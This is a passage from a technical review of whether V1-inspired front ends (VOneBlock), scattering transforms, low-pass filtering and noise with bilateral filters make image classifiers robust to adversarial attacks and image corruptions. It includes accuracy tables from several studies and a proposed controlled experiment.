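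However, an attack shifts many units at once, and combining their outputs makes the change easier to detect. If 100 units with independent noise had the same shift, the best guess would be right 67 percent of the time, rising to 92 percent with 1,000 units. The VOneBlock has about 1.6 million outputs, so its noise can hide a change only if the shifts are very small or affect few units. This would explain why VOneResNet50's advantage disappears at larger radii, and perhaps why versions with fewer channels resist attacks better.

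Dapello, Feather and colleagues looked for this overlap in 2021. They recorded many noisy responses of the VOneBlock to a clean image and to attacked versions of it, then trained a linear classifier to tell them apart. For VOneResNet50 they used ten images, with 5,000 samples of each. The classifier made more mistakes when the attack was weaker. The test may overstate the overlap because the classifier received only 5,000 random combinations of the VOneBlock's outputs, while the back end receives all the outputs.

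They also measured, layer by layer, how widely each network's responses to different attacked versions of one image spread out. At an attack radius of 8/255, the spread stayed roughly constant across the layers of an adversarially trained ResNet50. It grew in VOneResNet50, as it did in an ordinary ResNet50. But noise already spreads VOneResNet50's responses to a clean image, and weak attacks did not push the responses outside that range. Adversarial training thus seems to reduce the effect of an attack, while the noise masks it.

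This pattern comes from the noise rather than the V1 features. When Dapello, Feather and colleagues extended the analysis to more networks, a ResNet50 with added noise behaved like VOneResNet50, and a VOneResNet50 without noise behaved like an ordinary ResNet50. The pattern alone does not predict accuracy, since the ResNet50 with added noise is much less robust than VOneResNet50.

The back end removes only some of the noise. The researchers measured how easily a linear classifier could separate the noisy responses to different images, on a scale that reaches 2 when each image always produces the same response. VOneResNet50 scored 0.13 just after the noise layer and 0.91 at the last layer before the labels.

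More noise hides larger changes to an image but also makes different objects harder to distinguish. In a small VOneNet for CIFAR-10, Dapello, Feather and colleagues multiplied the variance of the Poisson-like noise by different constants and trained a new network for each. As the noise grew, accuracy under attack rose and then leveled off, while accuracy on clean images fell somewhat and responses to different categories overlapped more. The layer's noise level matches a measurement from monkeys and was not tuned for the best trade-off, so another level might give higher accuracy on the VOneNet benchmark.

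### Noise in training and noise in use

The overlap exists only while the noise is on, but training with noise may have a lasting effect. To separate the two effects, Dapello and colleagues switched off the noise in their noise-trained VOneResNet50, both while PGD built the attacks and while the network classified the attacked images. The network kept more than half of the complete model's gain in white-box accuracy over ResNet50.

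With noise turned off at test time, the VOneResNet50 trained with noise keeps more than half of the 34.7-point gain, which puts its accuracy at about 34 percent or higher. The VOneResNet50 trained without noise reaches only 20.5 percent, although the two networks have the same structure and equally little randomness at test time. The difference of at least 13 points must come from what the transition layer and the back end learned. Dapello and colleagues conclude that training with noise led these later layers to learn more robust representations, and credit this effect with most of the gain on their benchmark. The rest of the complete model's accuracy, up to 17 points, depends on having the noise on during the attack and classification.

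Training may have this effect because the noise added to each photograph changes on every pass, so the network cannot rely on patterns that depend on the exact responses of a few units. It does better with patterns that many units share, which are harder for a small attack to change. This is a conjecture, since Dapello and colleagues did not examine which patterns the back end uses.

The same effect appears in a network that recognizes speech. Dapello, Feather and colleagues added Gaussian noise to a simulation of the inner ear's output and trained a ResNet50 on it to identify which of 793 words was spoken in a two-second clip. Adding noise only during training made the network significantly more robust, and keeping it on during the attack and the test helped further. They chose the noise level by trying several, and robustness peaked at an intermediate one. This network has neither Gabor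 filters nor complex cells, so the lasting benefit of noisy training does not require a model of V1.

Training on noisy pixels, by contrast, hardly helps against attacks. The ResNet50 trained on generated noise and stylized photographs gained only 0.9 points. Dapello and colleagues compare this with the lasting effect of their own noise, but the two networks differ in more than where the noise enters. The network trained on noisy pixels was also trained on stylized images, and its first block had ordinary trained filters.

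Even so, the location of the noise may matter, because noise in a pixel reaches every unit whose receptive field includes that pixel and so produces related errors across units. Nie, Montoya and colleagues (2026), in *Perception of visual noise patterns depends on correlations produced in V1*, measured these correlations in a modified VOneBlock by comparing its channels' responses to images of random bright and dark dots. The correlations were weak, with an average magnitude of 0.0036 between simple-cell channels and 0.0044 between complex-cell channels, but they were systematic and stronger between units with small receptive fields.

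These weak correlations carried much of the information about the dots. Nie and colleagues trained another network to reconstruct the image from the block's responses. When they shuffled the responses across images, which left each channel's distribution intact but destroyed the correlations, the reconstructions lost much of the dot pattern. Later layers could use these correlations to recognize pixel noise and discount it. The noise layer adds an independent random value to every unit, so it creates no such correlations for them to use. Nie and colleagues did not train classifiers or run attacks, so they did not test this explanation.

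### Whether the noise misleads the attack

A randomized defense can look stronger than it is because the attacker computes a gradient for one draw of the noise, but the model uses a different draw at test time. Dapello and colleagues averaged gradients over several draws, which reduces this error but does not eliminate it.

Testing with the noise off resolves this concern for a large part of the gain, because a single gradient is then exact and the attack cannot fail because of an unlucky draw. The Brendel-Bethge check described earlier used the same network and makes it less likely that PGD missed an easy way to fool it. Accuracy well above ResNet50's therefore reflects a real property of the trained network, at least at these small radii.

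When Dapello and colleagues switched off the active noise, they removed two effects at once. The noise makes attacks more difficult, and it can also hide a perturbation from the back end. An ideal attacker would overcome only the first effect. The gap of up to 17 points could therefore come from any mixture of the two.

Su and Kempe's CIFAR-10 results show that this uncertainty can be large. They attacked the VOneBlock network with PGD, averaging 10 gradients at each step, and with the version of AutoAttack for random models. AutoAttack is supposed to be the harder test, and it was for the two networks without noise in the table below.

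| Model | Accuracy under PGD (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VOneBlock with noise | 9.5 | 27.6 |
| VOneBlock without noise | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Adversarially trained network | 31.5 | 26.2 |

The noisy network's accuracy was 27.6 percent under AutoAttack but 9.5 percent under PGD at the same radius. The AutoAttack result therefore overstates the network's robustness. One possible cause is that AutoAttack stops working on an image as soon as one noisy pass gives a wrong label, even if the next pass would give the right one. By AutoAttack alone, the noisy VOneBlock would seem slightly more robust than adversarial training, but under PGD it is much less robust.

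An attacker could also build the attack on a copy of VOneResNet50 with the noise off, where the gradient is exact, and then apply it to the noisy model. Dapello and colleagues did not test this combination, because they kept the noise either on or off for both steps. If this attack lowered accuracy well below 51.1 percent, part of the apparent benefit of active noise would come from a weak attack. If it did no better than averaged gradients, that would strengthen the case that the noise hides small changes from the back end.

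## Whether filters and noise not modelled on V1 work as well

Noise protects VOneResNet50 far better than it protects an ordinary ResNet50, so the filters in front of the noise must matter, but they may not have to resemble V1. Fixed weights stop a network from enlarging its responses to drown out the noise, and smooth filters remove some of the fine detail that an attacker can exploit. If those two properties explain the gain, many other filters would work equally well. Consistent with this explanation, drawing the VOneBlock's filter settings uniformly instead of from macaque data made little difference under attack. However, the uniform version still had Gabor filters and both simple and complex cells.

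*Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness* tests the rival explanation most directly. Su and Kempe presented it at a 2022 workshop on machine learning and the physical sciences and released it as a preprint in 2023. They replaced the VOneBlock with the wavelet scattering transform, a fixed sequence of filters from mathematics, then added Gaussian noise with the same variance for every response.

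### What the scattering transform computes

Stéphane Mallat introduced the scattering transform in 2012. A wavelet is a short wave that fades out on all sides. The one most often used for images is a Gabor filter with a small correction that makes its weights sum to zero, so it ignores uniform brightness. The transform has five steps:

1. Blur the image with a broad bell-shaped window, and keep one value for every few pixels. This records the local brightness.
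2. Filter the original image with wavelets at several orientations and scales. Each wavelet has two versions whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart.
3. Combine each pair of outputs as a complex cell does, but without dividing by √2. The result is called the modulus.
4. Blur the modulus with the same window as in step 1. This gives the first-order coefficients.
5. Filter the unblurred modulus from step 3 with coarser wavelets, take the modulus again, and blur it. This gives the second-order coefficients.

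In symbols, with x for the image, φ for the blurring window, ψ for a wavelet of a given orientation and scale λ, and ∗ for filtering, the three kinds of output are

$$S_0=x*\varphi,\qquad S_1=|x*\psi_{\lambda_1}|*\varphi,\qquad S_2=\big||x*\psi_{\lambda_1}|*\psi_{\lambda_2}\big|*\varphi$$

The fifth step recovers information that the blur in the fourth step removes. Suppose the modulus is 0.5 everywhere in one texture and alternates between 0 and 1 in narrow bands in another. Both have the same first-order coefficient, 0.5, but only the banded texture produces a second-order response.

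Su and Kempe's version turns a 32 by 32 pixel CIFAR-10 image into 243 channels on an 8 by 8 grid. Two scales and eight orientations would give this number. Each of the three color channels would then produce 81 values at each grid position, made up of 1 brightness value, 16 first-order coefficients and 64 second-order ones (each of the 8 fine wavelets followed by each of the 8 coarse ones).

The two front ends differ less than the title's contrast between wavelets and monkeys suggests, because steps 2 and 3 work like a complex cell. Much of the transform resembles a VOneBlock with only complex cells and a regular grid of filter settings in place of the macaque distributions. Because the transform has no simple cells, only its blurred brightness values distinguish a light line from a dark one. The blurring also means that the output changes little when the whole pattern shifts slightly, whereas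 the VOneBlock does no pooling. The VOneBlock also has no counterpart to the transform's second-order coefficients.

With its usual normalization, the transform also cannot increase the L2 distance between two images, because its filters together add no energy and taking the modulus never moves two values further apart. The VOneBlock can increase this distance, because changing one pixel affects hundreds of overlapping filters, and the combined change in their responses can exceed the change in the image.

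This limit alone doesn't explain robustness to the attacks in the study. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L2 change of 1.74. The weakest noise Su and Kempe used has a standard deviation of 0.1, which could not hide a change that large if the transform passed it on in full.

### Accuracy on CIFAR-10

Su and Kempe put the scattering transform in front of the same kind of small back end they used with the VOneBlock, and ran the same attacks at an L-infinity radius of 8/255. PGD took 20 steps of 2/255 each. The table shows averages of three training runs, except for the adversarially trained network, for which the paper gives no variation between runs.

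| Front end | Noise | Clean images (%) | PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOneBlock | Scaled to V1 spike counts | 58.7 | 9.5 | 27.6 |
| VOneBlock | Uniform, standard deviation 0.35 | 63.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |
| Scattering | None | 76.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Scattering | Uniform, standard deviation 0.10 | 56.3 | 20.7 | 39.8 |
| Scattering | Uniform, standard deviation 0.20 | 46.1 | 24.8 | 39.9 |
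| Scattering | Uniform, standard deviation 0.35 | 36.0 | 23.0 | 33.5 |
| Scattering | Variance equal to response | 58.6 | 4.1 | 22.9 |
| Fixed random filters | Scaled to V1 spike counts | 68.3 | 0.1 | 11.3 |
| Trained first layer, adversarial training | None | 58.1 | 31.5 | 26.2 |

With uniform noise of 0.10, the scattering network is 2.4 points less accurate than the VOneBlock network on clean images but 11.3 points more accurate under PGD. More noise raises accuracy under PGD only slightly and lowers accuracy on clean images by much more. Without noise, the scattering transform gives no protection, and V1 features alone give almost none at this radius.

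The AutoAttack column overstates the robustness of every noisy network in the study, not only the VOneBlock's, so scattering's large lead over adversarial training in that column is unreliable. A network's accuracy against the best attack can't exceed the lower of its two scores, which is 26.2 percent for the adversarially trained network and 20.7 percent for the scattering network with noise of 0.10.

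A stronger attack might lower the scattering score further. Su and Kempe computed 200 gradients per image with PGD, compared with 640 in the original VOneNet tests, and did not report how accuracy changed with more steps or more averaging. Their PGD also missed some successful attacks on a network with random filters and no noise, which kept 2.4 percent accuracy under PGD but none under AutoAttack. The modulus might also give PGD misleading gradients, in the same way as a complex cell.

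### Noise levels, back ends and clean accuracy

The comparison shows that a network built without macaque measurements can be more robust than one with the standard VOneBlock. It is much weaker evidence that scattering filters are better than V1-like ones, because the two networks also differ in their noise.

Su and Kempe conclude that noise must grow with the response for the VOneBlock to work, because the VOneBlock lost robustness with uniform noise. A simpler explanation is that the uniform noise was too weak. The strongest they tried with the VOneBlock had a standard deviation of 0.35, less than half the minimum of 0.76 for noise scaled to V1 spike counts. The uniform noise lowered the VOneBlock's clean accuracy by no more than 1.4 points, while the V1-scaled noise lowered it by 5.8.

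Noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 lowered the scattering network's clean accuracy by 20.2 points, but the VOneBlock's by only 0.6. The VOneBlock gives the back end 524,288 values per image, about 34 times as many as the scattering transform, so later layers can average the noise over many more responses. The scattering responses may also be smaller. Noise with the same standard deviation is therefore not necessarily equally strong relative to the signal in both networks.

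The fairest comparison in the table is between networks with similar clean accuracy, but the result depends on the type of noise. Scattering with uniform noise beats the VOneBlock by 11.3 points under PGD. Scattering with noise whose variance equals the response has almost the same clean accuracy as the VOneBlock but scores 5.4 points lower under PGD. Su and Kempe did not try V1-scaled noise with the scattering transform, or uniform noise of 0.76 or more with the VOneBlock.

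The comparison also covered several noise levels for scattering but only the biological level for the VOneBlock's scaled noise. Stronger noise made another small VOneNet more robust, so tuning the VOneBlock's noise might close part of the gap with scattering.

Both back ends have convolutional layers with 64 channels, but the scattering version omits one pooling step, and its final layer receives 1,024 values instead of 4,096. The VOneBlock may also be poorly suited to such small images. If its filters kept their original width of 25 pixels, each would span most of a 32-pixel image.

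Su and Kempe say the VOneBlock compared well with adversarial training in the original paper because the attacks were as weak as one sixteenth of the standard strength. That is fair for the weakest L-infinity attack, whose radius of 1/1020 is a sixteenth of the usual 4/255 on ImageNet. But they tested scattering only at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, so their results don't show whether scattering would match the VOneBlock on large photographs at the small radii where VOneNet does best.

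### Fixed random filters

Fixed filters and noise alone evidently do not explain the VOneBlock's robustness to PGD. Su and Kempe replaced the Gabor filters with a fixed layer of random weights (the random filters in the table) and kept the V1-scaled noise. Accuracy under PGD was 0.07 percent, compared with 9.5 percent for the VOneBlock.

This result is compatible with the idea that robustness depends on smooth filters, because random weights vary sharply from one pixel to the next and pass on fine detail. It also has the same problem with noise strength. Adding V1-scaled noise lowered the random-filter network's clean accuracy by only 0.4 points, so the noise was probably weak relative to the responses. A better test of filter shape would increase the noise until clean accuracy fell to the VOneBlock's level.

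Su and Kempe conclude that the VOneBlock loses all its robustness if any one of its components is missing. But the complete block reaches only 9.5 percent accuracy at a perturbation radius of 8/255, so almost any drop looks like a total loss. At smaller radii on ImageNet, VOneResNet50 kept most of its robustness gain without complex cells.

### An AlexNet with low-pass filters

A network may not need V1 features or noise to be as robust as a VOneNet. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) compared VOneAlexNet with LowpassAlexNet, a version of AlexNet that blurs its responses before reducing their resolution.

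Blurring prevents aliasing, in which a fine pattern turns into a false coarse one. If a row of responses alternates 1, 0, 1, 0 and the network keeps every second value, it gets 1, 1. If the pattern moves by one pixel, it gets 0, 0. Averaging neighboring values first gives 0.5 in both cases. An ordinary AlexNet skips this averaging, so tiny changes to fine detail can have large effects in later layers.

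On ImageNet, Feather and colleagues found no significant difference in robustness between LowpassAlexNet and VOneAlexNet for any type of adversarial perturbation they tested. Both were significantly more robust than the standard AlexNet. The statistical test used five random samples of 1,024 images for each network, so it reflects variation between images and not between training runs. It could also have missed a modest difference.

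The LowpassAlexNet result is some evidence against the view that the gain requires a model of V1. It also complicates the rival explanation, because LowpassAlexNet is described without any added noise, whereas Dapello and colleagues found that V1 features without noise do little for ResNet50. The difference may arise because LowpassAlexNet suppresses fine detail wherever it reduces resolution, while the VOneBlock filters only at the start. AlexNet may also benefit more from blurring than newer networks would.

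Feather and colleagues then tested whether the two networks discard the same information as people. They used model metamers, synthetic images that produce nearly the same responses in a network as a natural image. To make one, they started from random noise and repeatedly adjusted the pixels until the responses at a chosen stage of the network matched those to the natural image. If the network discards only information that people also discard, people should still recognize the object in the metamer.

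Twenty people sorted the images into 16 categories such as dog, chair and airplane. They recognized LowpassAlexNet's metamers considerably more often than VOneAlexNet's. The advantage was large at intermediate stages, but people still had trouble with metamers from the final stages. Other neural networks also recognized metamers from LowpassAlexNet's intermediate stages more easily.

Two networks can therefore be about equally robust for different reasons, and the one with a V1 front end can be less like human vision in what it ignores. The later, trained layers also determine what a metamer looks like, so this does not make the VOneBlock a poor model of V1. But aliasing in the VOneBlock may also make metamers less recognizable. The block keeps one response for every four pixels, which is enough only for stripes at least eight pixels apart, or 3.5 cycles per degree, while its filters cover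 frequencies up to 5.6 cycles per degree. Feather and colleagues suggest that biological vision avoids aliasing, so a V1 model with a finer grid might produce more recognizable metamers.

### Noise followed by bilateral filters

The next alternative processes the image before it reaches the neural network. In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness in CNNs* (June 2026), Stalder, Grewe and colleagues added Gaussian noise to every pixel value and then smoothed the image with repeated bilateral filters. They applied the same steps in training and in use. The filters have no preferred orientation, and their settings do not come from neural recordings, although the researchers mention human vision as one inspiration.

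A bilateral filter replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbors, giving less weight to neighbors that are distant or differ in brightness:

$$I'(p)=\frac{1}{W_p}\sum_{q}I(q)\,\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert p-q\rVert^2}{2\sigma_s^2}\right)\exp\left(-\frac{(I(p)-I(q))^2}{2\sigma_r^2}\right)$$

Here I(p) is the brightness at pixel p, q runs over its neighbors, and W_p makes the weights sum to one. σ_s sets how quickly a neighbor's weight falls with distance, and σ_r sets how quickly it falls with difference in brightness. The filter smooths faint variation and leaves strong edges sharp because neighbors that differ more in brightness count less. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and σ_r is 0.05, a neighbor that differs by 0.05 keeps 61 percent of its weight, while one that differs by 0.2 keeps 0.03 percent.

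Stalder and colleagues argue that noise and filters stop different attacks. The network misclassifies altered images that fall in small regions around each original image. If such a region is a thin thread, random noise will usually move an attacked image out of it. If it is a large ball, the image may stay inside despite the noise, but a filter that shrinks every change toward the original can move it out if the ball is far enough from the original. Both defenses fail only when the region is thick and close to the original.

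The argument requires an ideal filter that leaves every clean image unchanged, which no real filter does. The formula for the noise is also doubtful, because it treats the length of a noise vector with thousands of components as if it followed a one-dimensional bell curve, when that length hardly varies. The geometric picture is a useful hypothesis, but it doesn't predict how much accuracy a network will gain.

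The researchers tested the idea on EfficientNet-B0, a compact convolutional network, which they trained on CIFAR-10. The noise had a variance of 0.032, or a standard deviation of about 46 brightness levels. The two L-infinity attacks had a radius of 0.03, close to 8/255. One took 10 steps using a single gradient per step, and the other took 50 steps, averaging two gradients per step.

| Preprocessing | Clean images (%) | L-infinity, one gradient (%) | L-infinity, two gradients (%) | L2, radius 0.51 (%) |
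|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| Filters | 69.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 11.9 |
| Noise | 68.5 | 25.5 | 12.0 | 49.6 |
| Noise, then filters | 67.9 | 36.5 | 18.9 | 58.5 |
| Filters, then noise | 67.5 | 28.1 | 15.1 | 54.1 |

Pixel noise helps in this experiment, unlike in the earlier studies of training on noisy images. The noise stays on when the network classifies an image, and it is about six times as large as the attack's change to each pixel value. Goodfellow and colleagues used noise no larger than the attack.

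The accuracies under attack probably still overstate robustness. The stronger L-infinity attack averaged only two gradients, yet it cut accuracy for noise followed by filters from 36.5 to 18.9 percent. With 50 filter passes instead of 10, accuracy under this attack rose to 30.8 percent. A fast form of adversarial training reached 40.3 percent.

### Whether the two supralinear gains are alike

Under the two-gradient attack, filters alone add 1.0 point and noise alone adds 11.8, but noise followed by filters adds 18.7. Stalder and colleagues call this supralinear, as Dapello and colleagues do when V1 features are combined with noise. In both studies, a filter that does little by itself makes noise more effective.

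Stalder and colleagues' defense may work differently from VOneNet's because it adds noise before the filters, which can then remove some of the noise along with the attack. The VOneBlock filters the image first and adds noise to the responses. When Stalder and colleagues used that order, combining filters and noise gained 14.9 points under the two-gradient attack, slightly more than the 12.8 expected from adding their separate gains, and 52.8 points under the L2 attack, less than the expected 58.9. The order closest to VOneNet's therefore shows little sign of the interaction.

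Both studies also measure accuracy at a fixed radius, which can make additive effects look supralinear. The result also varies with the dataset. On Imagenet10, a set of photographs in ten ImageNet categories, the researchers used a radius of 0.015 (about 4/255) and stronger noise. Under the two-gradient attack, filters added 16.6 points and noise added 24.6, but the two together added only 25.6. The researchers suspect that each method alone had achieved most of the possible gain.

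### Adding noise and filters to adversarial training

Stalder and colleagues also combined their method with adversarial training by training Wide ResNets on attacked CIFAR-10 images and millions of synthetic ones. For a mid-sized network with the longest training, noise and filters raised accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 from 64.4 to 73.1 percent. Under the version of AutoAttack that averages gradients over the noise, accuracy was 70.9 percent, 6.5 points above the network without noise and filters. Clean accuracy stayed at about 90 percent.

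Their largest network reached 74.3 percent accuracy under standard AutoAttack, 0.6 points above the best earlier model they compare it with, which was larger and took longer to train. Under the noise-aware version of AutoAttack, the network's accuracy fell to 73.0 percent, below the earlier model's 73.7. Its accuracy on clean images was also lower, at 90.1 percent compared with 93.7. The network therefore scores higher only under the weaker attack, but the researchers estimate that it needed only about 35 percent of the earlier model's training computation. They also found that the benefit shrank as networks and training runs grew.

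Some of the benefit at large radii probably comes from misleading gradients. When the researchers used an attack that skips the noise and computes exact gradients through the filters alone, much of the extra advantage at larger radii disappeared, though the method still helped at the standard radius. A similar attack on VOneNet, using a noise-free copy, has not been tried.

These results make it plausible that a fixed front end with noise can add to adversarial training at the usual radius. Stalder and colleagues did not include a VOneBlock, so the results do not show whether one would do the same.

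### The case for modeling V1

A defender of V1 modeling can accept these findings and reply that the most successful replacement keeps the core of the V1 model. The scattering transform filters an image with Gabor-like waves and combines pairs of them the same way a complex cell does. Random filters with the same noise as the VOneBlock failed. On this reading, Su and Kempe replaced one rough model of V1 with another and tuned its noise.

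The VOneBlock is only an approximation of V1. Dapello and colleagues cite evidence that convolutional networks predict V1 responses slightly better than a bank of Gabor filters does. The VOneBlock's shortcomings as a defense could come from what it leaves out, such as divisive normalization, and a more faithful model might do better. This is hard to refute until someone builds such a model and tests it against adversarial attacks. But the model's inaccuracy also weakens any claim that the existing gain comes from faithful imitation of V1.

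The reply is weaker for the other two alternatives. LowpassAlexNet learns its filters and has no model of V1, and bilateral filters do not respond selectively to orientation, the best-known property of V1 neurons. Both make networks more robust. This is strong evidence that a network does not need V1's detailed properties to gain some adversarial robustness. No study has compared those properties on equal terms with a generic smooth filter of the same strength, so it is still unknown whether they give more robustness.

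### A matched experiment

A decisive experiment would train the same back end on the same photographs behind several fixed front ends, changing only the filters:

- The standard VOneBlock would be the reference.
- A scrambled version would keep the strength of each filter's response to every orientation and spatial frequency, but randomize the phases, which destroys the compact striped shape.
- A version with ring-shaped filters would keep the spatial frequencies but remove the preference for orientation.
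- A scattering transform would replace the sampled settings with a regular grid and add pooling.
- Random filters would test whether fixed weights are enough once the noise is strong enough.

All the front ends would need the same number of outputs, and the researchers would first scale the responses to the same average size and spread. They would then train each version at many noise levels, with both uniform and Poisson-like noise, and compare accuracy under attack between networks with equal accuracy on clean images. This would prevent a front end from scoring higher just because its noise was stronger.

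The attacks should cover all three norms, from the small radii of the VOneNet benchmark up to 4/255. They should include PGD with gradients averaged over many noise samples, attacks built on a noise-free copy of the model, and a method that uses no gradients. Training each version several times would show whether small differences are real.

If V1's filter shapes matter, the standard VOneBlock should outperform the scrambled and ring-shaped versions at every level of clean accuracy. If smooth filtering and noise are enough, those three should perform about equally well, and the random filters should do worse. If the random filters perform as well as the other three, the VOneBlock's advantage in earlier tests came mostly from the strength of its noise.

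## How much a V1 front end helps on corrupted images

The V1 front end raises average accuracy on ImageNet-C only slightly, from 38.8 to 40.0 percent, because it helps a lot on some corruptions and hurts a lot on others. The table shows the accuracy Dapello and colleagues measured on each corruption type, averaged over the five severities. The last column is for the ResNet50 adversarially trained at 4/255.

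| Corruption | ResNet50 (%) | VOneResNet50 (%) | Difference (points) | Adversarial training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 29.6 | 34.6 | +5.0 | 23.6 |
| Shot noise | 27.9 | 33.4 | +5.5 | 22.3 |
| Impulse noise | 24.5 | 31.9 | +7.4 | 14.8 |
| Defocus blur | 38.8 | 37.8 | −1.0 | 24.4 |
| Glass blur | 26.1 | 35.7 | +9.6 | 34.3 |
| Motion blur | 37.9 | 37.4 | −0.5 | 33.2 |
| Zoom blur | 34.5 | 34.0 | −0.5 | 34.9 |
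| Snow | 30.1 | 25.2 | −4.9 | 29.5 |
| Frost | 36.7 | 36.8 | +0.1 | 31.2 |
| Fog | 43.6 | 30.1 | −13.5 | 8.4 |
| Brightness | 66.8 | 62.4 | −4.4 | 54.1 |
| Contrast | 38.8 | 28.5 | −10.3 | 10.2 |
| Elastic transformation | 44.8 | 48.7 | +3.9 | 48.4 |
| Pixelation | 47.0 | 63.3 | +16.3 | 56.3 |
| JPEG compression | 55.1 | 61.0 | +5.9 | 58.7 |

The average therefore depends heavily on which corruptions the benchmark includes. The mean gain would be only 0.2 points over the 14 types other than pixelation, and 3.3 points over the 13 types other than fog and contrast. Pixelation is also the type on which ResNet50's accuracy varied most between training runs, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points.

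VOneResNet50 is less accurate than ResNet50 on clean images, so it compares slightly better when accuracy on corrupted images is measured as a share of clean accuracy. It keeps 56 percent of its clean accuracy on corrupted images, while ResNet50 keeps 51 percent.

Training on suitable images helps far more than adding a V1 front end. The network trained on generated noise and stylized photographs averages about 61 percent accuracy on the three noise types, while VOneResNet50 averages 33 percent. VOneResNet50 does better on only two types of corruption, pixelation and JPEG compression.

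### Why the front end does badly in fog

Dapello and colleagues also reported their ablation results by corruption type. The table shows how accuracy changed, in percentage points, when they removed one part of VOneResNet50 and retrained the network. Fine filters are those above 2 cycles per degree.

| Corruption | No noise layer | No fine filters | No complex cells | No simple cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
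| Gaussian noise | +2.2 | +6.8 | +1.0 | −6.1 |
| Shot noise | +2.2 | +7.3 | +1.2 | −5.4 |
| Impulse noise | +2.1 | +7.0 | +0.7 | −6.4 |
| Defocus blur | +3.3 | +5.6 | +1.2 | −4.1 |
| Glass blur | −5.5 | +11.5 | −1.5 | −4.2 |
| Motion blur | +0.9 | +3.7 | +0.2 | −4.9 |
| Zoom blur | +0.9 | +6.1 | +0.4 | −5.4 |
| Snow | +2.5 | +1.4 | +0.7 | −5.0 |
| Frost | +0.3 | −0.7 | +0.4 | −9.0 |
| Fog | +12.0 | −9.5 | +4.3 | −4.4 |
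| Brightness | +2.6 | −5.2 | +1.3 | −3.9 |
| Contrast | +10.0 | −4.4 | +2.9 | −4.8 |
| Elastic transformation | −2.8 | +2.4 | −0.5 | −3.9 |
| Pixelation | −4.0 | +1.9 | −1.2 | −3.5 |
| JPEG compression | −4.0 | −4.6 | −1.9 | −1.8 |

The noise layer causes nearly all of the loss of accuracy on fog and contrast. Without it, VOneResNet50 would reach 42.1 percent on fog and 38.5 percent on contrast, close to ResNet50's 43.6 and 38.8. Fog and contrast also account for nearly all of the 1.5-point rise in average accuracy when the noise is removed. Over the other 13 corruption types, the average change is less than 0.1 points.

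The likely reason is that low-contrast images produce weak responses. The response of a simple or complex cell shrinks roughly in proportion to contrast, but its noise shrinks less because the spontaneous activity of 0.073 spikes stays the same. In an average response of 0.324 spikes, the image contributes 0.251 spikes, or 0.44 times the standard deviation of the noise. If contrast falls to a quarter, the image contributes only 0.063 spikes, or 0.17 times the now smaller standard deviation. The back end would have to average nearly seven times as many similar units to recover the same precision.

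Without the noise layer, lower contrast shrinks all the responses by about the same factor, so most of the pattern across units stays intact. Low contrast still causes errors, as ResNet50's 38.8 percent shows, but the information is easier to recover than with the noise.

The noise layer improves accuracy on four types of corruption: glass blur, elastic transformation, pixelation and JPEG compression. It accounts for more than half of the front end's 9.6-point gain on glass blur and about two thirds of its 5.9-point gain on JPEG compression. All four distort small details but leave broad shapes at nearly full contrast. A back end trained with noise may classify these images more accurately because it relies less on the exact response of any one unit.

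The V1 features produce most of the other gains. Without the noise layer, VOneResNet50 is still about 12 points more accurate than ResNet50 on pixelation and 8 points on the three noise types. Pixelation turns an image into uniform blocks with sharp edges. Filters that span several blocks average out much of this false detail, and they partly cancel pixel noise in the same way.

### Fine and coarse patterns

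Removing the fine filters raises accuracy by about 7 points on each type of noise and by 3.7 to 11.5 points on each type of blur. On glass blur, VOneResNet50 without these filters reaches 47.2 percent, compared with 38.6 percent for the network trained on noise and stylized photographs. It also beats that network on defocus and zoom blur, although it was not trained on corrupted images.

A plausible explanation is that photographs have most of their contrast in coarse patterns, while pixel noise is spread evenly across all spatial frequencies, so the fine filters pick up the most noise relative to the image. Blur removes fine detail, which leaves these filters little to respond to, so they pass on mostly neural noise.

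The advantage reverses on fog, where accuracy without fine filters drops by another 9.5 points, to 20.6 percent. The fog in ImageNet-C is a cloudy pattern that varies slowly across the image, so it interferes most with coarse filters, while fine filters can still respond to the edges of objects. Accuracy on clean images also fell by 4.7 points, which probably explains part of the loss on fog and most of the loss on brightness and JPEG compression.

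Drawing the filter settings uniformly instead of from macaque data mainly affects accuracy on the three types of pixel noise, lowering it by 2.4 to 2.9 points. This fits the analysis by Barbulescu and colleagues, in which uniform sampling produced many tiny filters that pass pixel noise to the later layers.

### Why protection against attacks can make corruption worse

The noise layer, the complex cells and a smaller number of channels all make VOneResNet50 more resistant to attack, but each lowers its average accuracy on corrupted images.

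The noise layer has this effect because it masks small differences in response whatever their cause, including those produced by an object in fog or by a weak attack.

Results from adversarial training give some independent support for this explanation, because adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to small changes without adding noise to its responses. The adversarially trained ResNet50 does even worse than VOneResNet50 on fog and contrast, at 8.4 and 10.2 percent. Its largest gains over ordinary ResNet50 are on glass blur, elastic transformation, pixelation and JPEG compression, the same four corruptions that the noise layer helps with.

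Across all 15 corruption types, the effect of adversarial training correlates strongly with the effect of adding the noise layer (r = 0.96, or 0.88 without fog and contrast). This suggests that the accuracy losses come from insensitivity to small changes rather than from something specific to V1, but the comparison includes only one adversarially trained network and doesn't prove a shared cause.

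Removing the complex cells changes accuracy in the same direction as removing the noise on all 15 corruption types. The two sets of changes have a correlation of 0.98, but those from removing complex cells are about a third as large. This supports the earlier suggestion that a front end made only of simple cells has weaker noise, and it makes phase tolerance a less likely explanation for the effect of complex cells on corruptions. Removing the simple cells instead lowers accuracy on every type, with the largest loss on frost.

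### A retest with a modified front end

Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2025), in *Explicitly Modeling Subcortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, trained new copies of ResNet50 and VOneResNet50 on ImageNet. They changed the VOneBlock so that the image spans 7 degrees instead of 8, the filters go up to 8 cycles per degree instead of 5.6, and the noise matches spike counts in a 50-millisecond window instead of 25. This front end raised average accuracy on ImageNet-C from 38.8 to 40.4 percent but lowered clean accuracy from 75.4 to 72.9 percent.

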